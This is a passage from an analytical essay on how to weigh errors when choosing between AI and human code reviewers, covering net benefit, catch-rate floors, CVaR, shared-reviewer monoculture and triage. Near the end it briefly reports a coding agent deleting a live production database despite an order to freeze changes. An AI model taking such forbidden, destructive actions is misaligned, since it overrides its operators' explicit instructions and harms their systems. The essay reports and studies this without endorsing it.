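**The area under the ROC curve (AUC)** has a related flaw, which David Hand identified. AUC amounts to an average over many cost ratios, but each classifier's own scores determine how much weight each ratio gets. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, compare this to letting the choice of measuring instrument depend on the object being measured. Van Calster and colleagues defend AUC because it was meant to measure how well a model separates the two groups, not to reflect costs, and they recommend reporting it alongside a measure that includes costs. The two positions are compatible, since AUC can be a fair test of whether a reviewer can tell defective code from sound code even though it is a poor way to choose between two reviewers.

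Partial AUC covers only the part of the curve where recall or the false alarm rate is acceptable. This excludes thresholds that nobody would use, but it relies on a cut-off instead of weighting errors by their cost. Van Calster and colleagues object that requiring, say, at least 90% recall can imply very different thresholds, depending on the base rate and the false alarm rate.

**Recall at a fixed false alarm rate** measures a single point on the curve. If two reviewers check the same items and raise equally many false alarms, the one with higher recall is better however heavily misses are weighted against false alarms, as long as the misses are equally serious. The metric suits a team that can check only a limited number of flags a day. Without such a limit, it can favour the wrong reviewer, because each might do better at a different threshold.

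**The H-measure** is Hand's replacement for AUC. It also averages over cost ratios, but the researcher sets their weights in advance and uses the same weights for every classifier. For researchers who would rather not choose, Hand and Anagnostopoulos propose a default that depends on the base rate. If one item in a thousand is defective, the default gives the most weight to a ratio of 999 to one, which fits their example of credit card fraud. However, it spreads the weight so widely that only about 2% falls on ratios above 99 to one, so a researcher studying rare, serious defects should set a narrower range. The default also assumes that rarer defects do more damage, but a rare defect can be harmless.

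**Net benefit** comes from decision curve analysis, a method that medical researchers use to compare diagnostic tests. It requires the user to state the cost ratio through a threshold t, the lowest probability at which they would act:

net benefit = caught ÷ N − (false alarms ÷ N) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here N is the number of items. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares the last factor, t ÷ (1 − t), to an exchange rate between currencies. A doctor who would do a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, so the factor is one ninth. This reverses the threshold rule by using the threshold to infer how the doctor weighs a missed cancer against an unnecessary biopsy.

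Van Calster and colleagues calculate net benefit for a model that predicts which ovarian tumours are malignant. At a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 414 of 434 malignant tumours and 164 of 460 benign ones, for a net benefit of (414 − 164 ÷ 9) ÷ 894, or 0.44. Performing advanced surgery on every patient would have had a net benefit of 0.43. The model's AUC of 0.91 does not show how small its advantage over treating everyone was at that threshold. An AI reviewer needs the same comparison with flagging everything and with flagging nothing.

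| Metric | What it implies about the cost of errors |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | a miss costs the same as a false alarm |
| Severity-weighted recall | fixed ratios between kinds of miss; false alarms are free |
| F-beta | a ratio that changes with the reviewer's own score |
| AUC | many ratios, weighted by the reviewer's own scores |
| Partial AUC | as for AUC, within a cut-off on recall or false alarms |
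| Recall at a fixed false alarm rate | no ratio, but a fixed budget for false alarms |
| H-measure | many ratios, with the same weights for every reviewer |
| Net benefit | one ratio, which the user states |

Net benefit is the best of these measures for choosing an AI reviewer, because anyone who disagrees with the ratio can see it and change it. Its standard form treats all misses alike, so a team that cares about both routine and serious defects has to calculate it separately for each or go back to the full sum of expected costs.

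### When nobody knows the costs

Few companies know what a missed vulnerability will cost them, and the cost of the same error varies from case to case. Lombardo and colleagues list both problems among the main obstacles to using expected cost. Vickers and colleagues reply that the difficulty is unavoidable, because someone who can't say whether a 40% risk of cancer is high or low can't use a prediction to decide on a biopsy, however well researchers have evaluated the model. A company that turns on an AI reviewer has likewise accepted some cost ratio, even if nobody worked it out.

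The comparison doesn't need an exact cost ratio, though. It can report the break-even ratio, and people can judge whether the true ratio is likely to be higher or lower. In the invented example, people who can't put a price on a data leak may still be sure that it would cost more than 67 routine bugs. If they are, the human reviewer comes out ahead.

It can also test a range of weights. For the ovarian tumour model, clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5%, which makes a missed cancer as bad as 19 unnecessary operations, to 40%, which makes it as bad as 1.5. The model had a higher net benefit than treating everyone or no one across that range, so the clinicians didn't have to agree on a threshold. In the invented example, a company should choose the human if it puts K anywhere between 100 and 1,000, and the AI if it puts K between 5 and 50. If its range ran from 20 to 500,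 more test data on the reviewers wouldn't settle the choice by itself, and the company would have to find out more about what its incidents cost.

The range of thresholds used in an evaluation can reverse the ranking of models. Flores and colleagues compared four models that predict breast cancer risk, for deciding who should take a preventive drug. Guidelines put the risk threshold for taking the drug between 1.66% and 3%. One model, tuned for a threshold of 2%, had the highest average cost of the four over all thresholds but the lowest within the guideline range. Averaging over all thresholds gives weight to trade-offs that no doctor would accept.

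Missed defects cost some companies more than others, so a benchmark should publish the figures readers need to work out their own costs. *CR-Bench* (2026), the forerunner of CR-Bench-v2, reports recall separately for high-, medium- and low-severity bugs. All the agents it tested had their highest recall on high-severity bugs. A company that also had the number of bugs at each level and the false alarm rate could apply its own weights.

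### Telling the reviewer what errors cost

Independent researcher Solomon Lijo applies break-even costs to the time that AI saves. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, argues that a clock alone can't measure it, because skipping the checks also saves time. The title refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who shaved with two razors at once, saved 44 seconds, and then spent two minutes bandaging his throat. Lijo's measure is:

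break-even defect cost = minutes saved per task ÷ extra defects let through per task

Suppose a tool cuts 18 minutes from each task but adds three missed defects per hundred tasks. It is worth using only if dealing with a missed defect later takes less than 600 minutes. Lijo applies this calculation to an experiment in which consultants worked on a problem chosen to be hard for GPT-4. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred tasks. The AI was therefore worth using only if dealing with a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes, and for most clients it would take longer.

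Lijo also works out how long a person should spend checking a draft. In this model, q is the chance that the draft is defective, κ is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there, R is the cost of repairing one and c is the cost of letting one through. If the chance of not having found the defect falls exponentially with time, the best checking time is:

κ × ln(q ÷ q†), where q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

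Below an error rate of q†, checking isn't worth the time. Above it, a person who knows the true error rate lets defects through at the rate q† regardless of draft quality. Better drafts make the work faster but don't reduce this rate, because the checker responds by checking less. With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, q† is about 0.85%. Someone who thinks the drafts are ten times more reliable than they are can save about 12 minutes of working time per task, but loses about 33 minutes overall when the damage from the extra defects is included.

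Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked short briefs that each had nine financial figures from company filings, and some briefs contained one planted error. It could look up the source of one figure at a time. According to its instructions, each lookup took 3 minutes and an error that reached the client would use up 10 hours. Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error (27 ÷ 600).

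When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer largely followed this arithmetic. At 2%, it looked nothing up in three quarters of its reviews. At 5%, where checking everything and checking nothing were almost equally good choices, it checked every figure in 54% of reviews, and at 10% and above it always did. It hardly ever checked only some of the figures, although one lookup would have caught about a third of the planted errors. Lijo estimates that skipping partial checks wasted at most a few minutes per draft.

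The reviewer did much worse when the stated error rate was wrong. Lijo gave it 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30% but stated the rate as 3% in the instructions. It made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it was given the true rate. Using the time values in the instructions, understating the rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes in errors (0.225 × 600).

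The reviewer still recognised errors as well as before, and it corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it. This resembles the explanation that people miss rare targets because they search too briefly, except that the model had read the rate in its instructions instead of learning it from experience. A warning didn't help much. In another 40 reviews, the instructions also told the model to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of them, it described the 3% rate as unverified and then checked nothing. Across all 40, 17.5% of the briefs still contained a wrong figure.

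This suggests that a company's AI reviewer can apply a cost ratio given in its instructions, but that an optimistic base rate in the same instructions can undo the benefit. The evidence comes only from 540 sessions with one model, one kind of document and planted errors. The test also can't show how many errors the reviewer misses when they are truly rare, because none of the drafts at the 2% rate contained an error and only one at the 5% rate did.

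Lijo had also hoped to include natural errors, but Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheaper model that wrote the drafts, made none in 140 briefs. In 20 of those, the reviewer had no information about the drafter's record, and it checked every figure and corrected nothing. Drafting with Haiku and reviewing with Sonnet cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone and took 3.2 times as long. By the rule of three, 140 briefs without an error put the error rate below about 2.1%, which is under the 4.5% at which a full check pays for itself. At these prices, the company could have skipped the review.

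## When a minimum catch rate should override the average

An expected-cost comparison weights every kind of miss, so enough extra routine catches can always make up for one more serious miss. The opposing view is that no number of routine catches can justify a worse catch rate on serious defects. Under that view, a new reviewer's routine gains count only if it meets a minimum catch rate on serious defects, which can be a fixed rate or the rate of the people it replaces.

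### A price or a floor

Supporters of expected cost can point out that a minimum catch rate also weighs serious misses against routine ones, but inconsistently. Suppose a company requires 70% recall on serious defects. It must then reject a reviewer with 69%, even one that would save ten thousand hours of routine repairs a year. Above 70%, an extra serious miss barely changes a reviewer's average score, so if the company chooses among the passing reviewers by that score, it may prefer one with 71% recall on serious defects to one with 95%. A company that dreads data leaks could instead set K, the number of routine misses it counts as equal to one serious miss, at 10,000 and choose the reviewer with the lowest expected cost.

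But companies know K least well for the defects that could ruin them. Losses from serious defects are probably heavy-tailed, meaning a few enormous ones make up much of the total. Suppose that 99 in 100 missed serious defects cost as much as 50 routine misses, and the remaining one costs as much as 10,000. K then averages about 150, well above the break-even ratio of 67 in the invented example, so the company should choose the human. But if it estimates K from its last 20 missed serious defects, there is an 82% chance that none of them was the expensive kind. In that case, it would put K at 50 and choose the AI.

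A company can set a floor on serious recall without that estimate, though choosing 70% rather than 90% is still a judgement about the damage. It can also improve its estimate of K from other companies' incidents. Not knowing the damage is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that a floor is better than a high K.

### Christiano's low-stakes setting

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has described when an average is enough. In *Low-stakes alignment*, he calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. His formal target is a total shortfall, compared with a system that does what people want, of at most about

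ρ × k × √T

where T is the number of decisions, ρ is the most that one decision can cost and k is the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from the first. The shortfall per decision shrinks as T grows, and halves when T quadruples. (Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind only for simpler models than neural networks, but Christiano expects something similar to hold for those.) The target means little unless ρ × k, the damage possible before retraining, is small relative to everything at stake.

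Most routine defects fit this description, because each does little harm and somebody soon notices it. A missed vulnerability can meet neither condition, with a large ρ and a k that covers years of decisions. Small defects can also fall outside the description if nobody ever notices them. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate in a thousand tiny steps that people don't understand.

For high stakes, *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) proposes that a system should do as well as the best policy that never causes a catastrophe, which Christiano defines as an event so bad that we won't accept it even once. Avoiding catastrophes therefore comes before average performance. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits Christiano with separating these two goals. Ziegler worked on the high-stakes one with a kind of AI reviewer, a classifier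 that rejects a text generator's outputs until one looks safe.

Taken literally, Christiano's rule is too strict for code review. It assumes that some policy never causes a catastrophe, but only a reviewer that blocks everything is sure to let no serious defect through. The nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a more usable version. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* starts from the same concern, that training for average performance may not control rare harmful events. In a later plan, ARC proposes estimating how often a model will cause a catastrophe and training it until that estimate is acceptably small.

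### One flaw at 1,000 organisations

A single company's expected cost also leaves out what happens when many companies miss the same flaw. A flaw might be present at 1,000 organisations because they all use the same component, or because their coding tools made the same mistake. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) gave three models identical prompts and found, for example, template injection in every program for sending email.

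If 1,000 organisations each have their own human reviewer who catches the flaw 70% of the time, and the reviewers' misses are unrelated, about 300 organisations stay exposed. The number will nearly always be between 270 and 330. If they all use one AI reviewer instead, which has an 80% chance of catching the flaw and gives the same answer everywhere, the average falls to 200, but the actual number is either zero, with 80% probability, or all 1,000, with 20% probability. Over ten such flaws, the chance that at least one gets past every organisation is 89%.

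Each organisation does better with the AI, since its own risk falls from 30% to 20%. Society does better too, unless damage grows sufficiently faster than the number of victims. If damage is proportional to that number raised to the power a, expected damage is the same under both arrangements when 0.2 × 1,000ᵃ = 300ᵃ, so a is about 1.34. At a = 2, expected damage is more than twice as high with the AI as with human reviewers. Damage could grow this fast if there are too few specialists to repair 1,000 systems at once, or if customers have no unaffected supplier. It could also grow more slowly, because attackers can exploit only so many victims before a patch arrives.

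An expected-cost calculation can account for this if it covers everyone's losses, but no single company has a reason to include them. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved a related result in 2021. As *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises it, welfare can fall when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, even if it beats every alternative available to each of them. Their model is about firms choosing among candidates, so it supports the argument about vulnerabilities only by analogy.

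### Averaging only the worst outcomes

Financial risk managers use measures based only on the worst outcomes. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) compares two of them. Value at risk (VaR) at the 95% level is the smallest amount that losses will stay within 95% of the time. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the same level is the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes. The original definition assumes that losses vary smoothly, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extends it to discrete outcomes, as in this case.

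| Outcomes included in the average | Exposed with human reviewers | Exposed with the shared AI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 300 | 200 |
| Worst half | about 312 | 400 |
| Worst 20% | about 320 | 1,000 |
| Worst 5% | about 330 | 1,000 |

VaR can fail to reflect the danger at all. If the shared AI caught the flaw 96% of the time, its 95% VaR would be zero, because nobody would be exposed in 96% of outcomes. Its 95% CVaR would be 800, because all 1,000 organisations would be exposed in four fifths of the worst 5% of outcomes.

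That example also shows how heavily CVaR weights the worst outcomes. The 96% reviewer leaves 40 organisations exposed on average, yet it scores worse on CVaR than human reviewers who leave 300 exposed nearly every time. To match them, it would need a catch rate of about 98.4%. Few people would accept 260 extra exposed organisations per flaw to avoid a 4% chance of 1,000, unless exposing all 1,000 at once would be a much worse kind of disaster. CVaR is best used alongside the average, with a limit that somebody can justify.

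### Non-inferiority margins

Drug regulators have long set floors on performance. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by less than a margin fixed in advance. The trial succeeds when the 95% confidence interval for the standard treatment's effect minus the new one's lies entirely below the margin.

The US FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) distinguishes two margins. M1 is the whole effect of the standard treatment, so a new drug that loses less than M1 still does some good. M2 is the largest loss doctors would accept, and it is usually smaller. In one example, earlier trials showed the standard treatment for heart attacks cut mortality by at least 2.1 percentage points. The FDA decided that a replacement could lose no more than half of that effect, so its trial had to rule out a mortality increase of 1.05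 points over the standard treatment. The trial ruled this out, and the drug reached the market.

Researchers have tested AI-supported breast screening this way. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. In one group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, AI decided whether one or two radiologists read each scan and helped them find cancers. The main measure was interval cancers, which screening did not find but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so its upper end was just inside the 20% margin. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The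 trial tested for missed cancers first, instead of assuming that the saved work would make up for them. However, it did not test AI working without radiologists.

A company could copy the design. Suppose its human reviewers catch 70% of serious defects, and the company will accept an AI whose catch rate is at most five percentage points lower. An AI that also catches 70% would need a test with about 1,300 serious defects per reviewer to have an 80% chance of passing. An AI that catches 85% would need fewer than 70 defects per reviewer. An AI that is much better than people can therefore clear the floor with a much smaller test than one that is only as good.

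The test must also use defects that good reviewers catch more often than bad reviewers do. The FDA warns that careless trials make treatments look alike, which counts as success in a non-inferiority test. If the defects are so obvious that everybody catches them, any AI reviewer will appear non-inferior.

Regulators don't treat the margin as absolute. The FDA says a larger M2 may be justified if a drug has shown an important advantage, such as better safety. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) does not allow a wider margin for advantages that a company only hopes for, but a proven advantage can still make up for a modest loss when the agency weighs benefits against risks. Even here, then, a floor mainly stops people from accepting a loss in exchange for a gain they haven't yet demonstrated.

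### What a floor can get wrong

A minimum catch rate applies only to the items that get reviewed. In the invented example, the human catches 70% of serious defects and the AI catches 40%. If people have time to review only half of the changes and the rest ship unchecked, they catch 35% of all serious defects. The AI can check every change and would catch 40%, even though it fails any minimum near 70%. People catch more than the AI only if they review more than about 57% of the changes. Waiting for a human reviewer can also do harm, since a delayed security fix leaves the vulnerability open.

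The sensible correction is to apply the floor to everything that goes out, reviewed or not. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) derives such a floor from the yearly loss a company is willing to bear:

required catch rate = 1 − A ÷ (N × q × l)

Here A is the acceptable yearly loss, N the number of cases a year, q the share with an error and l the loss per error. In the paper's example, the company needs no checks at all up to 411 cases a day but must catch 75% of errors at 1,644. Its reviewers can check 600 cases a day and catch 85% of the errors in them. At 1,644 cases, they would catch only 31% of all errors, so the human process fails the floor too. (This floor limits the average loss, so it gives no special protection against a single enormous one.)

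Human reviewers can also fail by missing too much in the cases they do review. *READY or Not* (2026) studied policies that decide which of an AI agent's cases go to a person. When the study lowered the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80%, 311 of 496 policies met their reliability target only by sending every case to a person, which meant not deploying the agent. No policy that deployed the agent achieved a reliability above 77.5%. If the human reviewers also fall below the minimum catch rate, rejecting the AI still leaves the company with a process that fails.

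The last objection is that nobody may be able to tell whether a reviewer meets the minimum catch rate. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of planted defects, a reviewer must catch 29 out of 29. A reviewer that actually catches 95% would fail that test about three times in four. A company under pressure may then lower the minimum to a rate it can demonstrate. The EMA calls it bad practice to set an arbitrary margin because it is achievable, and says applicants should admit that they can't demonstrate the result. For an AI reviewer, that would mean keeping the current process, which is a safe default only if somebody has measured its catch rate too.

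### Where the two positions part

Much of the disagreement is about which people to compare the AI with. The FDA points out that if the standard treatment had no effect in a trial, nearly matching it doesn't show that a new drug works. Similarly, almost any classifier could match testers who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Supporters of expected cost would compare the AI with whoever does the job now, tired or not, which is the right comparison for deciding whether to switch. Supporters of a minimum catch rate would compare it with a careful specialist, which is fair only if the company would actually pay for one, as it should if a miss could ruin it. Either way, the baseline has to stay fixed. If each new version may be five percentage points worse than the last, four updates can lower recall from 70% to 50% without any version failing its test.

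Irreversible harm is a better reason for a minimum catch rate than severity alone. According to a 1995 US government statement that the FDA quotes, a new therapy must be as effective as existing ones if the disease is life-threatening, can cause irreversible harm, or is contagious and dangerous to others. A flaw in a widely used library resembles a contagious disease because the people it harms did not choose the reviewer.

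But companies can often make more actions reversible. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) recounts how a coding agent deleted a live production database in 2025 despite an order to freeze all changes. The data was recovered from a snapshot, and the vendor then separated test data from live data and improved its rollback. Ghanem proposes letting AI act alone, at full speed, when the organisation can undo the action in time, and requiring approval for everything else. Backups can make an accidental deletion a low-stakes error, for which expected cost works well as a criterion. But they can't reverse a leak, because nobody can make stolen data secret again.

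The case for a minimum catch rate for shared reviewers depends on how correlated reviewers' misses are. The 1,000-organisation example assumes that organisations sharing an AI all miss the same flaws, while human reviewers miss flaws independently. But human misses are correlated too. If the 1,000 organisations had reviewers like the unprompted ones in the experiments by Braz and colleagues, the SQL injection would leave about 350 exposed and the logged passwords about 970. If all human reviewers found the same 70% of flaws and missed the rest, human review would leave all 1,000 exposed 30% of the time, and the shared AI would be the safer choice.

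Dong's repeated readings showed that AI reviewers don't always give the same answer. Varied reviewers are most valuable when the flaw is in a shared component, because a single catch can protect everyone if somebody reports it and the maintainers release a fix. Among 1,000 independent reviewers, about 30 would find a flaw that only 3% of people notice.

The organisations could also be split among several AI reviewers. If half of them used a second AI with the same 80% catch rate and unrelated misses, the average number exposed would stay at 200, but the chance of all 1,000 being exposed would drop from 20% to 4%. Real models probably offer less protection than that. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that teams of AI agents cut vulnerabilities in code by up to half, but whichever model the team used, the reviewers missed some flaws, such as unsafe redirects to other websites,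 more often in later rounds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that separately developed models may share weaknesses.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that critics exaggerate the harm of relying on one algorithm. Its main example is hiring, where the number of jobs is fixed, so a shared algorithm changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. That argument doesn't carry over to vulnerabilities, because a flaw can expose anywhere from nobody to everybody. The paper's point that a single algorithm's faults may be easier to detect and correct does carry over. Once somebody has found a missed vulnerability by other means, one update could correct the shared reviewer at all 1,000 organisations.

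## Combining AI and human reviewers

A company can use both AI and human reviewers. The benefit depends on how often people catch what the AI misses, and on whether they still look carefully when they know an AI has already checked the item.

### Ways to share the work

In a common arrangement, the AI reviews everything and sends what it flags to a person, who decides. This reduces false alarms. In OpenAI's CriticGPT experiments, for example, people working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer nonexistent problems. But no person checks the items the AI passes. In the invented example with 10,000 items, the six serious defects that the AI misses still escape, along with any it flags that the person wrongly dismisses.

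Alternatively, the AI and the human can both review every item, and either can block it. A serious defect then gets through only when both miss it. The AI misses 60% of serious defects and the human 30%, so if their misses are unrelated, both miss 18% (0.6 × 0.3), or 1.8 of the ten. In theory this is the safest arrangement, but it saves no human time.

Triage saves most of it. The AI reviews all 10,000 items, and the human also reviews the 1,000 that look riskiest. Suppose that these hold eight of the ten serious defects. With unrelated misses, the number that escape is:

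8 × 0.6 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.64

The human alone would let three escape after reading ten times as much, and the AI alone would let six escape.

The AI and the human may miss some of the same defects, though. In the worst case, the AI misses everything the human misses, so it adds nothing on the items they both review. Triage then misses 8 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.6 serious defects, compared with 3 for the human alone. It would still miss at most 100 routine defects, compared with the human's 300. The human alone would be the better choice only if a serious miss were more than about 333 times as bad as a routine one (200 ÷ 0.6), compared with 67 times when the choice was between the human and the AI alone.

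### How good the risk score has to be

Eight out of ten is an optimistic assumption. Even if the AI's misses are unrelated to the human's, triage beats the human alone only if the riskiest 1,000 items contain more than about seven of the ten serious defects.

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk Using LLMs in Release Deployment* measured how well risk scores at Meta identify the changes that lead to severe incidents. The tenth of changes that a simple statistical model ranked riskiest included 27.9% of the changes that led to severe incidents, and the language models' riskiest tenth included about one and a half times as many. The table applies these results to the invented example, assuming that people review the riskiest changes and that their misses are unrelated to the AI's.

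| Share of changes people review | Incidents in that share, simple model | Serious defects that escape | Incidents in that share, language models | Serious defects that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 5.2 | 26% | 4.9 |
| 10% | 27.9% | 4.8 | 42% | 4.2 |
| 50% | 84.6% | 2.4 | 89% | 2.3 |

With these scores, people would have to review far more than a tenth of the changes to match a human who reads all of them. Adams and colleagues give 60% as an example for Meta's current risk score, which would leave about 3.5 escapes. People at Meta normally review changes before release, so these incidents come mostly from changes whose defects a reviewer had already missed. The scores may therefore do better on serious defects in general.

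### Do people catch what the AI misses?

In Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, the misses of the human testers and auto mode appear to be related. If they were unrelated, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, based on their usual refusal rate of 13.6%. They refused only six, a shortfall that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

Adding the testers to auto mode would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Even if the testers' misses had been unrelated to auto mode's, the combined rate would have been only 90.5%, so the testers added little mainly because they caught little themselves.

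The overlap could matter more for more careful reviewers. In the study, the odds that a tester refused a command were 3.1 times as high if auto mode also blocked it. If the two reviewers in the invented example were linked as strongly, 23% of serious defects would get past both of them instead of 18%. The table shows how that would affect each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Items people read | Escapes if misses are unrelated | Escapes if linked as in Anthropic's study | Escapes if the AI misses all that the human misses |
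|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 10,000 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| AI alone | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Human checks the AI's flags | about 1,350 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 6 |
| Both on every item | 10,000 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3 |
| Triage | 1,000 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.6 |

(The third row uses the 5% false alarm rate from the cost calculation. It also assumes that people judge a flagged item no better than any other, which is too pessimistic if the AI explains its flags well.)

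If the link from Anthropic's study holds for code reviewers, triage catches about as many serious defects as a human who reads everything, with a tenth of the reading. The link comes from people clicking through prompts, so it is only a rough guide to how code reviewers behave.

### Several AI passes

Another AI pass costs much less than another human reviewer. If the passes were independent, each would miss 60% of the serious defects left by the previous ones, and three passes together would miss about 2.2, fewer than the human does. But if each pass wrongly flagged 5% of the sound items, false alarms would rise from about 450 to 1,280.

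However, repeated passes by one model are usually correlated. Eight independent readings by Dong's auditor would have blocked about 60% of the faulty programs at least once, but the eight actual readings blocked only 30%.

Security audits, which give the model more freedom to decide where to look, vary more from run to run. In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, Momeu and Sen (2026) had two models audit the same code 24 times under different instructions. The code, git2, lets Rust programs use a C library. Rust is designed to prevent memory errors, but mistakes in this connecting layer can reintroduce them. The audits found 51 distinct defects that were not already public. Of these, 15 turned up in only one audit, and only 14 in at least half of them.

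An AI judge rated only one of the 838 findings false, so extra audits added sorting work rather than false alarms. The cheaper model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, found the most defects when its instructions set a target of 25 findings. Three such audits cost about $9 in total and found 38 new defects, while a single audit by Claude Opus 5.5 without guidance cost about the same and found 15 to 28. But the three audits produced 190 findings, and only about a third met the study's standards, which required evidence from a run and one report per cause.

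Repeating audits also doesn't help find a kind of defect that none of them looks for. Some functions in Rust are safe only under certain conditions, which their documentation should state. Unless the instructions mentioned this requirement, neither model found any new cases where the documentation stated these conditions inadequately.

Using different models may help more. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that Echo, a security vendor, compared three models on three open-source projects. The models produced 446 findings, which came down to 121 distinct issues after Echo removed repeats, false alarms, documented behaviour and unreachable flaws. One issue was found by all three models, 20 were each found by exactly two, and the other 100 were each found by only one.

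Some of this disagreement would probably appear between two runs of the same model, as it did in the Rust study. The low overlap also suggests that the models missed many issues. The Chao1 estimator puts the total at 121 + 100² ÷ (2 × 20), or 371 issues, which would leave about 250 that no model found. This estimate is rough because it pools three projects and models of different strength.

Keeping only the findings that two passes agree on limits false alarms, but in Echo's comparison it would have discarded 100 of the 121 issues, including any serious ones that only one model noticed. Testing each finding is slower but loses fewer issues. The models rated 45% of the issues as high or critical, and only 26% kept such a rating after validation. For one issue, the three verdicts were "critical", "high" and "documented behaviour", but testing showed its severity was low.

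### Risk-based review at Meta

Meta's RADAR system is a form of triage, but it starts from the safe end. A change goes to a person unless it passes every check. Fixed rules first exclude some code altogether, such as open-source code. The risk score must then be low enough. By default, a change written by a person has to rank among the safest 5%, while one from a trusted automated tool can come from the safest 50%. Finally, a language model reads the change and must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that it contains only safe kinds of edit, such as removing unused code or adding tests. Any sign of risk, such as a possible logic error, sends the change to a person. (Some mechanical edits skip the language model because Meta has approved the tool that makes them.)

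Meta also requires one group of automated tools to have had no production incidents in the past 60 days. Approved changes from these tools wait a set time before being merged, so a person can still reject them.

Meta's study of risk scores suggests how much selecting low-risk changes lowers RADAR's incident rate. The safest half of changes held only about 15% of severe incidents, so this selection alone would cut the incident rate to less than a fifth of the riskier half's. The rest of the fiftyfold difference in incident rate between RADAR's changes and others could come from the language model or from the narrow range of edits that qualify, and the published figures don't separate the two.

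A footnote in the paper is more useful for the question of overlap. According to it, domain experts examined all the incidents among RADAR's changes and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have detected any of them, though the wording is ambiguous. If they were right, Meta lost nothing by removing human reviewers from those changes. But it is hard to judge afterwards what a reviewer would have noticed.

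Triage is also supposed to free people to look harder at risky changes. Adams and colleagues report that review took 35% less time for changes handled by RADAR than for changes reviewed by people. They don't report whether people now catch more defects in the changes they still review, and they leave the rate of escaped defects for future research.

### AI-supported breast screening

The strongest evidence on a combined system comes from the Swedish MASAI screening trial, because it randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI support. With AI support, each scan received a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

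Gommers and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women screened with AI and 1.76 without it. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer interval cancers at stage T2 or beyond (38 compared with 48), though these two differences could be due to chance.

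Most of the rise in recall came from finding more cancers at screening, not from fewer interval cancers appearing later. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) gives detection rates of 6.4 per thousand with AI and 5.0 without. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per thousand, recall would still have risen to about 78% (6.4 ÷ 8.16). Some of the extra cancers may never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

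Interval cancers are also an imprecise measure of misses. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 119 of them from a Swiss programme and found no visible sign of cancer on 69% of the original scans. If the proportion was similar in Sweden, only about 0.55 of the 1.76 interval cancers per thousand were visible enough for a radiologist to catch. The observed drop of 0.21 per thousand would then be a large improvement, if it was real.

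Screening data also show how much the cancers AI misses overlap with those people miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the version of the AI used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that Norwegian screening had found, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. A second radiologist who read only the top-scored exams would therefore see most of the cancers that people catch and fewer than half of those they miss. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's system detected 54.1% of all cancers but 25.0% of interval cancers. Cancers that were invisible at screening explain part of both gaps. Detecting a quarter of the cancers people missed is still useful, and in a simulation where Google's AI replaced the second reader, detection rose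 by 17.7%.

### When people lean on the AI

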